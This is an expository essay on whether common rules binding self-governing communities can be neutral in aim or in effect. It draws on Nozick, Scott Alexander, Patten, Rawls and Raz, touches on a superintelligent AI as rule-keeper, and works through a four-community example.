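# Neutral Aims and Unequal Effects in Rules Between Self-Governing Communities

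## Common rules for self-governing communities and two senses of neutrality

People disagree about what makes a life worth living, and political philosophers have long asked whether a government can be neutral among their answers. Neutrality has two main senses. A rule is neutral in aim if its makers do not adopt it to favour any view of the good life. It is neutral in effect if it helps and hinders all such views equally. Rules are often neutral in aim but not in effect. For example, a town council may ban loud noise after ten at night only so that people can sleep, but the ban will still burden a congregation that drums until midnight more than anyone else.

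The problem is easier to isolate when many self-governing communities make their own internal rules but share a set of common rules that bind them all. Each community can live as it chooses within its borders, so the remaining disputes are mostly about whether the common rules are fair between communities. Several writers have proposed such arrangements, and some have put a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, in charge.

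### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known proposal comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick admitted that such a state might seem too dull to inspire anyone. In the last chapter, "A Framework for Utopia", he replied that the structure of the minimal state is what can be saved from the utopian tradition.

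Nozick thought people too different for any single society to suit them all, so his utopia, unlike most earlier utopias, is a collection of communities that people can found, join and leave as they choose. His argument starts from a thought experiment in which anyone can imagine a world into existence and live there with whatever inhabitants they like, but the inhabitants have the same power and can leave for worlds of their own. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nobody could keep a world in which everyone else was a servant, because the servants would leave. Nozick compared these stable worlds to what economists call the core of an economy, meaning the arrangements from which no group could withdraw and do better by dealing only among themselves.

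In the real world, communities may be attacked by their neighbours, moving takes money and can separate friends, and a community can hide from its members how others live. Nozick therefore gives a central authority the job of preventing invasions and settling disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully. A community may be as strict within its own borders as its members like, even though the framework around it is libertarian. No planner has to know beforehand which communities are good, because people try them and leave those they dislike. Nozick called this process a filter device, in contrast to a design device, by which someone works out the best society in advance. He also regarded the minimal state as neutral even though its prohibitions benefit some people more than others.

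### Alexander's Archipelago

Forty years later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) proposed much the same design in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. One version of the essay notes that Nozick had presented it as the culmination of libertarian principles, and the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who called it Patchwork, as the culmination of conservative ones. Alexander had then reinvented it for an online role-playing game as the culmination of liberal principles. That people with such different politics could each claim the scheme is some evidence that the case for it need not rest on one view of the good life, but not that all views would do equally well under it.

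Alexander's scheme responds to a problem in ordinary liberalism. Leaving everyone alone is not enough, because what people do in public changes how their neighbours live. A tobacco billboard directly harms nobody, yet more people will smoke where it stands. But once a government may act against indirect harms, every faction can describe what it dislikes as one, and people return to fighting over whose virtue to enforce. Alexander would instead let people who share a standard of virtue go and live by it together.

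In the essay, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Religious conservatives take one, as do social-justice activists, admirers of Ayn Rand and people who want to lose weight. The wizard then sets up a central authority, UniGov, with an army that every community contributes to. UniGov uses the army against anyone who invades a neighbour. It also stops damage that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions, and forbids communities to broadcast unwanted media at one another. Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and a community that tries to prevent this faces destruction. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to ask to leave. People who use the services of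 a high-tax community and then move away to escape the bill pay a higher rate of tax in their new home.

On Alexander's account, liberalism works only if everyone can see that its guiding principle is neutral, so the principle "can't be the Bible, or Atlas Shrugged". This kind of neutrality concerns the reasons for a rule, which can't rest on one philosophy's judgement of the others. Even small choices that meet this standard could still have unequal effects. The list of communities that children hear always starts with UniGov's own capital, which Alexander calls an "inoffensive, neutral option". Some community has to come first, but children who hear about the capital first may be more likely to end up there.

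Alexander did not think the scheme was practical. There is no empty archipelago, and people have jobs, friends and property that keep them from moving. Americans can already move between fifty states with quite different laws, but few do so for political reasons.

### An AI as the rule-keeper

Both designs need a rule-keeper to interpret and enforce the common rules. It must be strong enough to restrain every community and fair enough not to use that strength to favour some over others. In Alexander's design, a wizard who has no wish to rule provides one. Some writers on AI assign the role to a machine.

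An early version is the "Sysop Scenario" (short for system operator, the person who administers a computer system), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). A single AI would underlie all the communities, letting people live as they pleased and intervening only when someone tried to abuse another being or take over the rest. Yudkowsky argued that this would avoid two dangers of giving each community its own superintelligence. Most of these superintelligences might be benign, but if there were enough of them, one would eventually be an aggressor and take over everyone who lacked perfect defences. If communities did have perfect defences, nobody could stop one that tortured its inhabitants.

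Yudkowsky held this view tentatively. He strongly doubted that the future would contain anything as familiar as a set of separate communities, and thought there would be no case for a Sysop if someone showed that it would not help. His views have since changed considerably. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post that recalls an early public talk on the Sysop, compares that proposal with his present call for a global ban on superintelligence.

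In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes daily life under such a rule-keeper in more detail. In his "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, an AI divides the Earth into sectors, including a knowledge sector, a hedonistic sector and many pious ones. Universal rules include bans on harming people, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds local rules. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. The AI gives all children a basic education, which teaches them that they are free to move. Tegmark does not recommend this scenario, and he discusses its drawbacks at length. It is one of the twelve futures from the book that Conn (2017) lists in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*.

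Others want to include AI systems in the arrangement without putting them in charge of it. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, argues that effective altruists, rationalists and AI alignment researchers now nearly agree that a good society would follow Nozick's idea after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work. Ramsahoye proposes a parliament of AI delegates, each of which represents one culture and bargains with the others.

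### Intentions, policies and effects

Whoever keeps the rules, calling them neutral makes a claim about something in particular, but the word "neutral" does not specify what. A *conception of the good* is a view of what makes a life worth living, whether held by one person or shared by a whole community. A *way of life* is the set of practices through which people live out such a conception.

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten describes policy-making as a sequence in which a state has intentions *I*, then adopts a policy *P*, which it can expect to have effects *E*. A claim of neutrality may be about any of the three.

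*Neutrality of aim* concerns *I*. A rule has it when its makers do not adopt it to help or hinder a conception of the good, or because they judge one conception better than another. The条件 about reasons is called *neutrality of justification*, and a rule meets it when the case for the rule does not rest on a judgement about which conception is better. Patten uses "aim" only for the attempt to help or hinder, and treats aim and justification as two forms of "neutrality of intentions". A rule can have neutrality of justification without neutrality of aim. For example, a government that subsidises the larger of two churches because it fears riots if that church declines is trying to make one conception of the good succeed, but its reason is to keep the peace, and it need not think the larger church is closer to the truth.

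*Neutrality of effect* concerns *E*. A rule has it when the rule and any offsets help or hinder every conception of the good equally, measured from a stated baseline. The *baseline* is the situation with which one compares the rule's results, and the choice of baseline can change whether the rule counts as neutral. The night-time ban leaves the drumming congregation worse off than it would be in a town with no rules about noise, but perhaps better off than in a town where angry neighbours smash the drums. An *offset* is a further measure meant to cancel the rule's unequal effects, such as a grant to soundproof the congregation's hall.

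Patten uses two measures of whether a conception of the good is helped. Popularity is how many people hold it, and realizability is how easily those people can live by it. A land tax might leave a monastery with as many monks as before but make their way of life much harder to follow.

The effects in Patten's scheme are those one can expect when the state adopts the policy. This matters for a superintelligent rule-keeper, which could presumably foresee far more than a parliament can, including more of the unequal effects of its rules. Foreseeing those effects would not make them its aim, since it could adopt the rules for other reasons.

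Patten also defends neutrality of treatment, which concerns *P*. Rules are neutral in this sense if they themselves give every conception of the good equivalent help or hindrance, whatever the results.

The contrast between aims and effects came into general use in the 1980s. Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, examined neutrality as a demand about results in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Patten adapts the two measures of success from that book. In a 1988 article, the liberal philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect and abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable. Will Kymlicka drew a similar distinction between neutrality about consequences and neutrality about justification in "Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality" (1989), and argued that liberals such as Rawls were committed only to neutrality about justification.

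### Four communities and four rules

A single example can carry these distinctions. Four communities live side by side, each with its own conception of the good.

| Community | Conception of the good | Way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Trading city | People should choose their own path and prosper by it | Open markets, few local rules, a welcome for newcomers |
| Equal-sharing commune | People live well only as equals | Members pool their income and draw equal shares |
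| Strict religious settlement | A good life obeys God's law | Daily worship, religious schooling, large families, little contact with outsiders |
| Converting community | Nobody lives well until everyone accepts the true faith | Preaching to outsiders, and conquest where preaching fails |

The communities live under four common rules. The reason for each rule does not depend on ranking one conception of the good above another, but each rule could still have unequal effects.

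The rule against using force across borders is meant to keep the peace, without which no community can count on living as it wishes. It takes away nothing that the trading city values, but it deprives the converting community of the method it relies on when preaching fails. Nozick distinguished utopians who hope to persuade everyone to live in one way from those who would force everyone to, and expected the second group to oppose his framework. Ramsahoye thinks that even an expansionist culture might accept such a rule as a bargain that keeps its own territory safe. Its members would then have to live with a desire to take over the world that they could not act on.

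Any adult may leave one community for another, which is called *exit*. Someone can believe that a community should not imprison its members without thinking badly of that community. But the trading city can pay a surgeon far more than the commune's equal share, so the commune may lose the people who put most into the common pool. Alexander imagines an extra tax on people who leave high-tax communities, which would offset this loss if the money went back to the commune. Alexander hesitates over sending the money back, because a lesbian who had fled a conservative Christian colony would then be paying the people who oppressed her. If UniGov kept the money, the tax would still discourage people from leaving but would not compensate the community they left.

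One common rule requires that every child be taught that other communities exist, because the right to leave is worth little to someone who does not know there is anywhere to go. Children in the trading city meet outsiders every day and will learn nothing new from the lesson. In the religious settlement, where parents try to raise children within one tradition, the lesson could lower *retention*, the share of children raised in a community who stay in it as adults. Nozick anticipated this conflict when he wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives the world holds, but that a community might think it important that they not hear about a sexually permissive one a hundred miles away. One complaint in Tegmark's scenario comes from parents, who worry that their children will choose to move to sectors whose conduct the parents find outrageous.

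Communities receive land in proportion to their population, so each person counts equally, whatever they believe. Yudkowsky suggested a similar rule for the Solar System, with an equal share for each of the six billion people then alive. The unequal effect depends on how often people are counted. If they are counted only once, the religious settlement, with its large families, must spread the same land over more people in every generation. If they are counted again every generation, the settlement gains land at the expense of communities that have fewer children. Yudkowsky suggested dividing once and requiring that every new citizen receive a minimum holding at the start of life, so that population growth could not push people into poverty. That reason, too, is neutral between conceptions of the good, but the requirement would most restrict people who believe that a good life includes many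 children.

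## Philosophical arguments about neutral aims

Critics of neutrality often call it an illusion because any set of rules will favour some ways of life over others. Defenders tend to reply that they promised only neutral reasons, not equal effects. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, describes this exchange and agrees with the philosopher Richard Arneson that the two sides are often arguing about different things. The defenders' reply works only if rules can have neutral aims, which some philosophers also doubt.

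A neutral aim is probably easier to achieve in common rules than in the laws of an ordinary state. A state has to decide whether to fund opera and whether to tax gambling, which is hard to do without some view of what is worth doing. Perfectionists hold that governments may act on such views, and some defenders of neutrality partly agree. Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal’s Wager*, attributes to Rawls and Brian Barry the position that neutrality governs a core of decisions, such as the essentials of a constitution, and that perfectionist reasons may guide the rest. Among self-governing communities, the common rules are roughly that core, and each community can be as perfectionist as it likes internally.

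### Nozick on rules with unequal benefits

In a passage called "The Nonneutral State", Nozick discusses the complaint that even a minimal state is partisan. Such a state enforces contracts and forbids theft, and some people end up much richer than others under those rules. A person who would do well by seizing other people's property might say that the state has taken sides.

Nozick answers with the example of the law against rape. Suppose that some men are potential rapists and no women are. The law then protects women and restrains only men, but it would be absurd for a potential rapist to call it sexist. People have a right to control their own bodies and to be safe from force, and that right justifies the law regardless of whom it benefits. On Nozick's view, unequal benefits do not make such a law non-neutral if people adopted or keep it for roughly the reason that justifies it, and not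 for the sake of those benefits.

The rule against using force across borders fits this pattern. It burdens the converting community far more than the trading city, but the need for peace would justify it just as well if the trading city had the army instead.

Nozick says that calling a rule non-neutral presupposes that it is unfair. So anyone who wants to know whether the land rule is neutral must first find out whether it is just, and the commune and the trading city will disagree about that for the same reasons that they disagree about property. Nozick accepts this, since his point is that critics cannot avoid the question of justice by pointing to who gets rich. He makes a similar reply to Marxists who hold that law grows out of economic relations. Even if they are right about where a law came from, it may still be a good law.

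Nozick then raises a harder case in brackets and leaves it open. A rule might be well justified even though the people who maintain it do so for its unequal benefits. Suppose the communities vote every ten years on whether to keep the right of exit, and the trading city's delegates, who have the deciding votes, support it only because it brings them the commune's surgeons. The rule then no longer counts as neutral under Nozick's condition. But repealing it would penalize the commune's unhappy members for the city's motives by taking away their right to leave.

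Patten writes that a state has neutral intentions if appropriate reasons support its policies or could support them. This definition allows two answers about the right of exit. If it is enough that appropriate reasons could support the rule, it passes the test whatever the delegates' motives, and nobody needs to find out what those motives were. The problem with this reading is that a clever lawyer can find a neutral reason for almost anything. If the reasons must be the delegates' real ones, the delegates fail the test, even though fair-minded people would also have chosen the rule they voted for.

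The delegates' motives matter mostly because they help predict what the delegates will do next. They are likely to read the rule generously when a surgeon leaves the commune and narrowly when a rich merchant wants to take money out of the city. They will lose interest in the rule if the surgeons start moving the other way. So it seems best to keep the rule but have someone else interpret it. The conduct of the people in charge over time will also give some evidence of whether they would keep the same rule if it benefited the other side.

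### Purpose, justification and the state church

Neutrality of aim covers both a rule's purpose and its justification. Patten also finds this distinction in Arneson's *Neutrality and Utility* (1990). For example, a government that subsidises the larger church because it fears riots has a partisan purpose but a neutral justification.

A policy can also have a neutral aim but rest on a reason that is not neutral. Clarke mentions John Locke's argument that forcing people into a religion is pointless, because devotion requires inner persuasion, which force cannot produce. A ruler who tolerated every faith for this reason would not be trying to help or hinder any of them. But the reason includes a judgement about which kind of religious life is worth having, and a community that values outward observance for its own sake could reject it.

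Even keeping the peace is a neutral reason only if civil peace is uncontroversially good for every member of the society, a condition Arneson states in a note about one of his examples. Most communities would agree that peace is good for everyone. The converting community might not, since it thinks peace does its neighbours no good if it leaves them in error.

Patten's main objection is that a law can be neutral in both purpose and justification and still be plainly partisan. Suppose that legislators don't know whether the majority's religion is true, but make it the official religion because many citizens will then respect the state more and the state can do its other work better. These social benefits are both their purpose and their whole justification for the law, and they have made no judgement about the religion's worth. Yet an official church is about the clearest example there is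 of a non-neutral law.

This case differs slightly from the subsidy that prevents riots. The subsidy works only if it keeps the larger church going, so the church's success is part of the plan. An official church might earn respect for the state even if attendance fell, so the church's success is at most a side effect.

The same could happen among the four communities. If large families made the religious settlement the majority, a rule-keeper might open every hearing with the settlement's prayers, only because most people would then obey its rulings with less policing. The commune and the trading city would have good reason to object, but not to the rule-keeper's aim. Patten concludes that a test of intentions permits too much, and he proposes judging rules by how they treat each conception of the good.

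Nozick's test is stricter and would probably exclude the official church. He justifies the law against rape by appeal to a right, and his minimal state may use force only to protect rights, which do not include a right to more obedient neighbours. But only someone who accepts Nozick's account of rights can give this answer, and communities that disagree about how to live are likely to disagree about rights too.

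### Nagel's charge of individualism

Peace and the freedom to leave may be goals that only some conceptions of the good recommend. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a similar doubt about Rawls, who had asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it or their own conception of the good. People in this imagined "original position" would want only things useful for almost any life, such as liberties and income, so it was supposed to favour no conception. Nagel replied that it assumes a liberal, individualist ideal in which the best anyone can hope for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", so long as the rights of others are safe. He thought liberties and income were less useful to someone who believes that people can live well only in a particular type of society.

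Common rules between communities are open to the same charge. *A Liberal Theory of the Good?* (1987) argues that liberalism is not neutral about the good life, and identifies liberalism's distinctive thesis as the claim that individuals are the primary bearers of preferences. Two of the four rules seem to rest on this claim. The right of exit belongs to each adult, and no community has a matching right to keep its members. The land rule is based on the number of people. Someone in the religious settlement might think that what matters is a people that lasts for centuries, and that members have no right to damage it by leaving.

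Patten names Kymlicka and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron as critics of Nagel on this point. Kymlicka argued in his 1989 article that critics who find Rawls too individualistic have misread him, because people who want to live communally also need money and legal rights, and they are free to pool what they have. This is a good answer for the equal-sharing commune, whose members can combine their land and farm it as they like. It is a weaker answer for the religious settlement, which has the means to live as it wishes but fears that its children will leave. It is no answer for the converting community, which cannot reach its goal with its own resources because it wants to change other people.

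Waldron replies more generally that people can have partisan reasons for staying neutral in a particular dispute, so liberals do not contradict themselves if they value neutrality for reasons that not everyone shares.

In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), Nagel returned, this time as a defender of liberalism, to the suspicion that all the pleas for toleration disguise a campaign to put the state behind a secular, individualistic and libertine morality. As evidence of good faith, he pointed out that American liberals have long defended the free speech of people they detest. That is some reason to think liberals are sincere, but a sincerely held principle can still suit secular people better than devout ones.

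### Whether neutrality needs a neutral foundation

If Nagel's charge is right, a defender of neutral aims can either look for a foundation that everybody shares or admit that the foundation is partisan. The philosopher Charles Larmore thought that neutrality needs a shared foundation, one that is itself neutral. As *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains, he thought that John Stuart Mill's principles do not favour any conception of the good, but that Mill's argument for them rests on the value of individuality, which many people reject.

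Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, tries to defend neutrality without appealing to autonomy or equality, because he thinks such arguments risk begging the question against anyone who does not already value those things. He starts from people who doubt that any conception of the good is objectively valid, and asks what they would agree to if they bargained rationally. He argues that they would agree to neutrality of consequences, rather than the neutrality of justification that most liberals defend. He also admits that coalitions might keep overturning each other's bargains, in which case there would be no rational grounds for recommending any one of them. The religious settlement could fairly object that scepticism about God's law is a strange starting point for a rule that is supposed to be neutral about that law.

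Clarke appeals to the fear of oppression, which far more people share. Suppose a government may act on views about the good life, and the true view justifies force, as it might if God requires a certain kind of worship. Then even a government with correct beliefs would have reason to oppress people. If the government ignores such views, people lose whatever a wise perfectionist government would have done for them, but Clarke thinks that loss is worth accepting. He calls this argument a reverse Pascal's wager, after Pascal's claim that it is safer to believe in God than not to.

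The philosopher George Sher, whom Clarke is answering, had pointed out that a neutral government may still oppress people for the sake of security or prosperity. Clarke agrees and claims only that neutrality removes one motive for oppression. The wager has a more serious limit when communities differ as much as these four do. Someone who is certain that unbelievers go to hell will not think forced worship is the worse outcome, so for the converting community the wager counts against neutrality.

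Patten admits that the foundation of neutrality is partisan but denies that this is a problem. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning one that follows from other values, which need not be neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has stayed out of their quarrel. Its motive is partial to Sweden, but it is still neutral between the other two. Patten bases neutrality on self-determination, by which he means people's ability to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. Nagel's objection therefore does not undermine Patten's argument, because Patten never claimed that its foundation was neutral.

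This reply limits who is owed neutrality. If neutrality exists for the sake of self-determination, the rule-keeper does not owe it to conceptions of the good that are hostile to the self-determination of others. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sets nearly the same limit, excluding people who want to coerce others without a public justification. Even where neutrality is due, Patten treats it as a weighty reason that other important values can sometimes outweigh.

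Patten argues that a person with a hostile conception cannot consistently complain about being left out, because they would be demanding that the state respect everyone's opportunity for self-determination and also help take that opportunity away from others. This argument works against a converter who asks for fair treatment. But a converter might say only that the faith is true and that the rule-keeper is obstructing it. This converter rejects the value on which Patten's neutrality rests, so there is no contradiction.

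### Communities that want to change their neighbours

Nozick sorted utopians by what they want for other people. Existential utopians want their own kind of community to exist and survive, so that those who like it can live there. Missionary utopians want everyone to live in one way, but would only use persuasion. Imperialistic utopians want the same and are willing to use force. The commune and the religious settlement are existential. The converting community is missionary at first and becomes imperialistic once preaching fails.

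Nozick thought existential utopians could support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries would support it too, because they want people to join them freely, though they would not especially admire the variety it allows. Imperialists would oppose it as long as anyone disagreed with them. He expected nearly every utopian to accept the framework eventually, since most of them believe that good people will freely choose the right way of life. The exception is someone who thinks that people are incurably corrupt but that the right way of life is still best for them, and who will therefore want to impose it forever.

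A framework can also restrict missionaries. UniGov bans unwanted broadcasts, so a community that seeks converts would still have trouble reaching anyone even if it gave up conquest.

In *The framework for utopia*, Bader works out how much Nozick's framework can offer such people. On this account, a community is utopian if none of its members can think of another lasting community they would rather belong to. They must stay because they prefer it, not because moving is expensive or someone stops them. A framework succeeds if every community in it is utopian.

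Bader argues that the minimal state is the most extensive state that could succeed whatever people wanted. Any further restriction on what communities may be like would disappoint somebody who wanted to live without it. The compulsory lesson about other communities is probably such a restriction, because some parents in the religious settlement would rather live somewhere without it.

Imperialist communities are an apparent counterexample to the neutrality of Nozick's framework, and several critics have said that it outlaws them. Bader replies that it forbids only imperialist behaviour. A community that wants to convert others can still govern itself by its own law and hope to conquer the world, provided it does not attempt to do so. If its members prefer no other community to their own, the framework has succeeded for them too.

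The argument depends on counting only people's preferences about the community they belong to. People also have preferences about how others live and about the framework itself, and Bader leaves these out because they cannot all be satisfied. The settlement can have daily worship while the commune has equal shares. But if the converters want the commune to worship and the commune does not want to, one side's preference must go unmet. Preferences about the common rules conflict in the same way, because there is only one set of them. Any framework is imposed on people who would prefer another, and abolishing it would satisfy only the anarchists.

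Bader thinks this answers critics who accuse Nozick of bringing in moral judgements to deal with imperialists. Utopia is supposed to be the best world for each person in it, and no world could be best for everyone if people's wishes about one another had to count. The ban on conquest therefore follows from the idea of utopia and needs no theory of rights.

Bader acknowledges that the framework can give imperialists a community they prefer to any other, but cannot promise them the world they want. This is a large loss for the converting community, which holds that nobody lives well until everyone accepts the faith. By their own standards, its members would not be living well even at home among people who agree with them. The religious settlement loses much less, because it can achieve almost everything it values inside its own borders.

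Under this argument, it also doesn't matter how people come to be content. Bader points out that a world would count as a utopia even if someone had brainwashed or killed everyone who was dissatisfied. If the converting community could change everybody's beliefs overnight, nobody would then want to live anywhere else, and the result would pass the same test that ruled out conquest. The religious settlement could pass more easily by keeping its children from ever hearing of other places. To forbid these methods, a rule-keeper would need a view about how people should arrive at their beliefs. It could base the ban on self-determination, but the converters reject that value.

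Bader also finds that Nozick's theory of rights and the argument from preferences support different rights of exit. Suppose the commune trains a surgeon who promises in return to stay for twenty years but wants to leave after five. Under Nozick's theory, the commune may hold the surgeon to the contract, but under the argument from preferences it may not, because the surgeon would now rather live elsewhere. Neither argument ranks trading above sharing, yet the commune does better under the first and the trading city under the second. A rule-keeper with an entirely neutral aim would still have to choose between the two arguments.

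The choice is harder if the commune would collapse without its surgeon. Forcing one unhappy person to stay would then let everyone else live in the community they like best. Bader notes that when not everyone can be fully satisfied, someone has to decide how much each person's preferences count, and the argument from preferences cannot do that without the moral judgements it was supposed to avoid.

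A rule-keeper's aim can still be neutral in some ways. Suppose a second converting community has a different faith and is equally determined to bring in the whole world. The two cannot both succeed. A rule-keeper that stops both from using force does not have to decide which faith is true, and it would treat an army of atheists the same way. Its aim can be neutral between the two faiths, and between either faith and the ways of life in the commune and the city. But the converting communities are right that the common rules are not neutral about whether people may force others to live well.

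## Philosophical arguments against equal effects, and a worked model

A rule-keeper that cannot satisfy everyone about its aims might promise equal effects instead. Almost every philosopher who writes on neutrality thinks this is hopeless, and most dismiss it in a few lines. Tahzib gives the usual argument that no state can achieve neutrality of effect, because it forbids advantaging one conception of the good over another and any law will advantage some over others. The philosopher Matthew Kramer calls the idea a "preposterous infeasibility".

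Rawls, Raz, Kymlicka and Arneson all argued against neutrality of effect, but their reasons support different conclusions. A government might be unable to produce equal effects, able to produce them only with knowledge and power that it lacks, or able to produce them but wrong to try. A superintelligent rule-keeper might succeed if equal effects are only impracticable for human governments, but if they are undesirable, it should not pursue them however capable it is.

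### Ways of life that need what others forbid

Some people can live as they wish only if others cannot. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, discusses the legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski's example of a militantly atheist state that stops someone from becoming a priest. Sadurski thought a state could be neutral here by considering the particular resources this ambition requires. Iwasa replies that a state that gives the person a chance at the priesthood has sided against citizens whose ideal is an atheist community.

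Self-governing communities remove much of this problem. The atheists can have a community without priests, and the would-be priest can join the religious settlement. The conflict returns when one community's way of life depends on people outside it. The converting community needs the commune's members to accept the faith, but they want to keep living as they do.

This makes equal success impossible, but neutrality of effect requires only equal help or hindrance. The ban on force hinders the converters badly, and a rule-keeper could in principle hinder the commune just as badly by forbidding its members to pool their income. The effects would then be equal, but nobody would be better off. Equal effects are therefore possible even when ways of life are incompatible, but sometimes only in a form that no one has reason to want.

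Iwasa's argument uses simple arithmetic. In the example, the common rules must set a single level of something, and one community wants −4 while another wants 6. A level of 1 is five units from each, so both are equally dissatisfied. If a third community wants exactly 1, no level is equally far from all three. The rule-keeper can get close to equality by choosing an absurd level such as 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what the communities want, but Iwasa notes that none of them would want it.

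This result depends on the rules setting only one thing. If they set two, such as the hours of quiet and the size of a harbour fee, then three communities usually have a point equally far from all of them, just as three points on a page usually lie on one circle. With four communities, the rules usually need to set three things. A rule-keeper who can adjust more things therefore has a better chance of reaching equality, although the equal point may still be far from what anyone wants.

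### Rawls on how institutions shape belief

Rawls gave up neutrality of effect because of what he called "the facts of commonsense political sociology". In the passage Tahzib quotes, Rawls says that a state's actions are bound to influence which doctrines last and gain followers, and that it is futile to try to counteract this influence, or even to find out for political purposes how deep it goes.

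It is hard to deny that institutions influence belief. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls calls the variety of beliefs in a democracy the normal result of a culture of free institutions. But this alone does not rule out equal effects, because a government could try to offset an unequal influence. Rawls therefore also needs his claim that governments can neither measure these influences well enough nor counteract them. That claim is about what governments can do, so it supports his description of neutrality of effect as "impracticable" but might not hold for a superintelligence.

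Some of the influences would be easier to remove than others. Tahzib lists official languages and national holidays among the policies that states often adopt for neutral reasons, such as social cohesion, but that still promote one culture. A rule-keeper that translated perfectly could hold its hearings in every language. Making every community's holy day the common day of rest would be harder, because such a day is useful only if everyone takes it together. The rule-keeper could rotate the day, but the religious settlement would hardly be satisfied if the common day of rest fell on its sabbath only one time in four.

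Rawls was more worried about education. He conceded that a liberal education might, "in effect, though not in intention", bring children up as liberals in their whole outlook. The religious settlement could say the same about the compulsory lesson on other communities, because a child who learns that there are other places to live, and that anyone may move to them, also learns to see the settlement as one option among several. Rawls thought people might have to accept such effects, often with regret. He also admitted in a footnote that abandoning neutrality of effect could make public life excessively secular. Tahzib asks, as the philosopher Burleigh Wilkins asked Rawls, whether regret is enough.

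Rawls had in mind a society that people "enter only by birth and exit only by death". Here, people can leave their community, though they remain under the common rules wherever they go. In an ordinary state, someone who loses their faith may stay in the village and keep attending services for their family's sake. If transport to a trading city is free, the same person may leave. A small influence on belief could therefore change the size of a community faster than that of a church in Rawls's society.

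### Raz and the choice of a baseline

Raz asks what counts as helping or hindering. In an example that Iwasa quotes from *The Morality of Freedom*, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay has no dealings with either. Uruguay could sell them something that both find useful but only one lacks. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay is hindering the country with the shortage and must start selling to it to be neutral. But by the ordinary understanding of neutrality, Uruguay would break its neutrality if it began supplying one side during the war.

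Sadurski answers that both countries went to war with rational expectations about who would supply them. Neither was counting on Uruguay, so Uruguay takes nothing from either by staying out. Iwasa objects that people in the same circumstances can have different expectations, depending on what they assume.

The two countries' expectations are one possible baseline. Raz argued more generally that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline, that different baselines give conflicting answers, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one over another.

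Tahzib tests several baselines for equal effects on the United Kingdom, whose population is 60% Christian, 25% atheist, 5% Muslim and 2% Hindu. If the baseline is equal numbers, the state should apparently try to make Hindus as numerous as Christians, which is odd. If the baseline is the present proportions, the state must preserve a pattern that plainly partisan past policies may have produced. The baseline could instead be a fair opportunity for everyone to live as they choose, but then the moral justification comes entirely from fairness, and neutrality may add nothing.

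The effect of the ban on using force across borders depends on what it is compared with. Compared with a world with no common rules where the converting community has the strongest army, the ban hinders the converters and helps everyone they would have conquered. Compared with a world where all four communities already leave each other in peace, it changes almost nothing. Compared with a world with no common rules where the trading city has the strongest army, it may protect the converters.

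Even so, once the communities have agreed on a baseline, whether a rule has equal effects is a factual question, and the answer will sometimes be yes. Before they agree, the question has no answer, and each community has an incentive to propose the baseline from which it has lost most. They might choose the day they all accepted the common rules. Everyone would know that date in advance, which is useful, but it would favour whichever communities happened to be large and rich at the time.

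### Two measures of success

The communities would also have to agree on which of Patten's two measures of success to use, how popular an ideal is or how easy it is to live by. Raz similarly distinguished a narrower neutrality, which concerns only people's chances of living by the ideals they already have, from a wider one, which also concerns how likely they are to adopt one ideal rather than another. He assumed that neutralists were committed to the wider version unless they gave a reason to prefer the narrower. Iwasa reports that Sadurski thought the wider version impossible and unnecessary but the narrower one realistic.

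The two measures often move in different directions. After the compulsory lesson, the adults of the religious settlement can worship as before, but fewer of their children may join them. The opposite might happen in the equal-sharing commune. If poor newcomers join for an equal share, the commune grows, but each share gets smaller and life there gets harder. A rule-keeper could send money to restore the old standard of living, but that would attract more newcomers. To restore the old numbers, it would have to turn people away.

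The measures also affect each other. A religious settlement that falls below a certain size will run short of teachers and marriage partners, so losing members eventually makes its way of life harder for those who stay. In a commune, gaining members may make life harder if sharing works only where everyone knows everyone else.

It may therefore be impossible to equalize both measures. A rule-keeper could equalize only one, but the choice of which one would not be neutral. The converting community cares most about how many people accept the faith, while the trading city cares whether people can live as they choose and hardly minds if they later choose differently. A rule-keeper that measured only ease of living would be judging the converters by something close to the trading city's idea of success.

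One way to choose between neutral reasons and equal impact is to ask why neutrality matters. *Neutrality, Political* says that the principle itself does not settle the choice, and suggests that the deeper values behind it must. If neutrality exists so that people can live by what they believe, a community's numbers matter only when they make a life easier or harder. They may matter more if neutrality exists to keep the peace, since a community that sees itself dying out may become desperate.

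### Whether offsets can cancel unequal effects

Neutrality of effect allows for offsets, so the fact that every law has unequal effects does not defeat it by itself. Critics must also show that the offsets would fail.

Offsets have effects of their own. The rule-keeper might tax the trading city to compensate the commune for the surgeons it loses. The tax burdens trade, which the city values. The commune starts to depend on money from a market economy, which its members may dislike, and the payments may attract people who want the money more than the equality. The rule-keeper then has to offset these effects too.

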